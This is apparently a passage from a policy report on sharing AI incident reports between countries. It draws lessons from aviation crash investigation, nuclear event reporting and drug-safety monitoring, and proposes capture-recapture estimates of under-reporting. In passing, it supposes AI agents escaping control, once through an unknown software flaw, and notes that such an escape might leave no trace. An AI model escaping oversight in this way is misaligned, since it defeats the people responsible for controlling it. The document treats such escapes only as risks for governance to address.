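Aviation has binding international rules for reporting and investigating crashes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an airliner crashes must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, the airline's home country, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It must also investigate the crash and let those countries send representatives. Countries can opt out of particular standards by telling ICAO how their own rules differ.

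Annex 13 requires investigations to aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must protect cockpit recordings and witness statements unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the damage to future investigations. Gomez and colleagues note that Annex 13 also applies the no-blame principle to serious near misses.

Even so, compliance is patchy. Countries are supposed to publish a final report, if possible within a year. In 2023 the airlines' trade association, IATA, complained that investigators had produced final reports meeting the convention's requirements for fewer than half of the accidents in the previous five years. Other countries had probably heard of the remaining accidents, but they never received many of the lessons from them.

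Aviation also produces comparable rates. ICAO publishes accidents per million departures for different regions of the world, which works for three reasons:

- Countries use one definition of an accident. For example, an injury is serious if it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours.
- A crashed airliner is very hard to hide, so nearly all accidents enter the record.
- Departures come from a separate source, not from accident reports.

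Even with such good data, most countries have too few accidents for a ranking. The worldwide rate has recently been around two accidents per million departures. By the rule of three, a country with 300,000 departures and no accidents could still have a true rate of up to 10 per million, five times the world average.

Robotaxis are the closest AI equivalent. Their serious crashes are hard to hide, and operators can count kilometres as airlines count departures.

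### The nuclear event scale and reporting system

The Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident in 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Later that year, countries adopted a convention on early notification. A member must promptly tell the countries at risk, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about any accident that could spread a significant amount of radioactive material across a border.

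Other countries can sometimes detect a radioactive release that nobody has reported. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The measurements suggested that it came from the southern Urals in Russia, but no government has accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the release may not have met the convention's threshold for reporting. An escaped AI agent may leave no equivalent trace, so other countries would be less likely to notice if a government didn't report it.

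Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale voluntarily and rate their own events. The scale has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Countries agree to share events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours. The ratings are public, so countries that report get no special protection. First ratings can also be far off, as when Japan put the 2011 Fukushima accident at Level 4 and raised it to Level 7 a month later.

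The scale's official guidance advises against using it to compare countries' safety, because events at Level 2 and above are rare and countries publish minor events differently. An AI severity scale would have the same problem. It would help the public understand how bad one incident was, but a country's number of Level 1 incidents would mostly reflect its reporting rules.

Regulators share more detail through a separate system for nuclear operating experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's nuclear agency. Countries voluntarily report the causes of events, and only participants can read the full reports. Countries have submitted roughly 80 reports a year for more than 400 reactors, or about one per reactor every five years. Because countries report events that others can learn from, the number of reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The IAEA has separate systems for power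 plants, fuel facilities and research reactors, according to Wei and Heim.

### International drug-safety reporting

The WHO set up its drug-monitoring programme in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. More than 150 countries now take part. Their national centres collect reports of suspected side effects, remove the names of the patients and of the people who filed the reports, and send the reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Countries join voluntarily, but many legally require drug companies to report serious reactions. Doctors can usually choose whether to report.

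Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The total number of doses taken is also often unknown, so reports can't be used to work out how often a drug causes harm, or whether medicines are safer in one country than another.

A database of drug reactions can reveal dangerous drugs even when many reactions go unreported, because analysts compare proportions. Suppose the database contains 1,000 reports about a drug, and 50 of them (5%) mention liver failure. If only 1% of the reports about other drugs mention it, the drug has five times the expected share and regulators should investigate. This method works as long as doctors miss similar proportions of liver failures and other reactions. It can mislead if news coverage makes doctors watch for one reaction.

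Regulators could use the same method for AI. If 20% of the reports about one company's agents involved leaked data, compared with 4% of the reports about other agents, regulators would have a good reason to examine that company's agents, though they wouldn't know how many leaks there had been per task. The method would suit Singapore's pilot because it requires many reports in common categories but no measure of how much the agents are used.

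### Learning, accountability and comparison

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable for them, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. For example, a pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake has a reason not to report it. They suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one for industry and another that lets citizens' complaints trigger audits.

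They also recommend collecting reports from several groups, since different people see different incidents. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. In its database of collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Wei and Heim think AI may need something similar, because the developer, the company using the model and the people affected may each know only part of what happened.

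Sharing incident reports can help governments learn from incidents and compare countries, but these goals can conflict because each new reporting channel also raises a country's published incident rate. Participants can choose which incidents to share and describe in detail if the goal is learning, but comparison requires them to report every incident above a common threshold, including routine ones, along with how much people used the systems.

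### Why governments hold back

Legal liability discourages even companies that want to be open, because a candid report could help someone sue them. US aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, while still letting victims use the facts. Governments could protect AI incident reports in the same way. The protection would also have to hold abroad, since a company won't say much in a confidential report to Singapore if a court in another country can order its release.

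Companies also worry that a foreign government will pass their trade secrets to a rival. This is a good reason to withhold model weights, training methods and source code. But to act on an incident, another government only needs to know what the system did, which version was involved, who may be at risk and whether the incident is over. An investigator who needs more could inspect the withheld material at the company.

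National security is a harder problem. If agents escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the recipient of a full report would learn how to attack that software. A government could therefore first share only which systems are at risk and how to protect them, and withhold the method until the flaw is fixed. Some officials also object to international bodies on principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A direct exchange between two governments avoids that objection, but neither can check what the other leaves out.

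Incident reports about military systems are probably the hardest to get governments to share. Huxiu retells a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that the chatbot wrongly concluded the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst stopped the operation to board the ship. The Pentagon declined to comment. The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested would leave out such a case if existing rules exclude military AI, although this kind of mistake could start a fight between two nuclear powers.

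Nuclear accident reporting offers a precedent for including at least some military cases. The early notification convention covers reactors on warships, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have said they will also report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they don't have to reveal how the weapons work. The two countries could agree on something equally narrow for AI, such as an immediate warning when an AI error has set forces in motion against the other side. So far, Bessent says, the presidents have agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but this doesn't require either country to report mistakes.

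Finally, governments fear that being candid will make them look worse, as has happened in public health. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that it was being punished for its ability to detect new variants. Assurances that nobody will misuse incident figures are unlikely to persuade officials who remember this.

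It is better to measure governments' candour directly, by applying capture-recapture to their reports and those of users. In this invented example, users in two countries report incidents to a neutral body, which checks how many of them the governments had already reported.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by the government | 60 | 10 |
| Incidents reported by users | 40 | 40 |
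| User reports the government had already reported | 30 | 5 |
| Estimated share the government reports | 75% | 12.5% |
| Estimated total | 80 | 80 |

On the governments' figures, A looks six times worse than B, but the two countries may well have had the same number of incidents. Allowing for chance, A's total could be from 70 to about 100 and B's from 45 to about 240. The lower figures are the incidents already known. If users and governments tend to notice the same conspicuous failures, both estimates are also too low. But the difference in how openly the two governments report is too large to be chance, and a government can improve its score for openness only by reporting more.

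### Confidential exchange, a neutral body or totals only

| Remedy | Use for learning | Use for comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential exchange between authorities | High, because reports can be detailed | Possible for officials if both sides report every event above a threshold | The public can't check the results |
| Neutral body that receives individual reports | High, if it passes on anonymised lessons | High, if it also receives exposure data and can audit | Governments have to trust it with their data |
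| Published totals only | Low | Low without a common threshold, exposure data and an audit | Readers can't remove events that the other country wouldn't count |

Confidential exchange is the easiest of these to start, and it suits urgent warnings. Publishing only totals protects secrets, but it removes the details people could learn from and leaves only numbers that they are likely to use to rank countries.

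A neutral body could serve both purposes separately. It could give engineers and regulators descriptions of failures without company names, and publish rates for a few severe types of incident, counted again under one definition, with a range for how many incidents each country probably missed. The Uppsala centre shows that many governments will send reports to a body in another country, though those reports concern medicines, not technology that armies use.

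The Paris Call's signatories could try this on a small scale, since they have already agreed to publish evaluation findings in a common format. The United States and China are unlikely to hand individual reports to such a body soon. Their channel could still prevent a misunderstanding, but only if neither government treats the number of alerts as a score, since that would give each a reason not to call.
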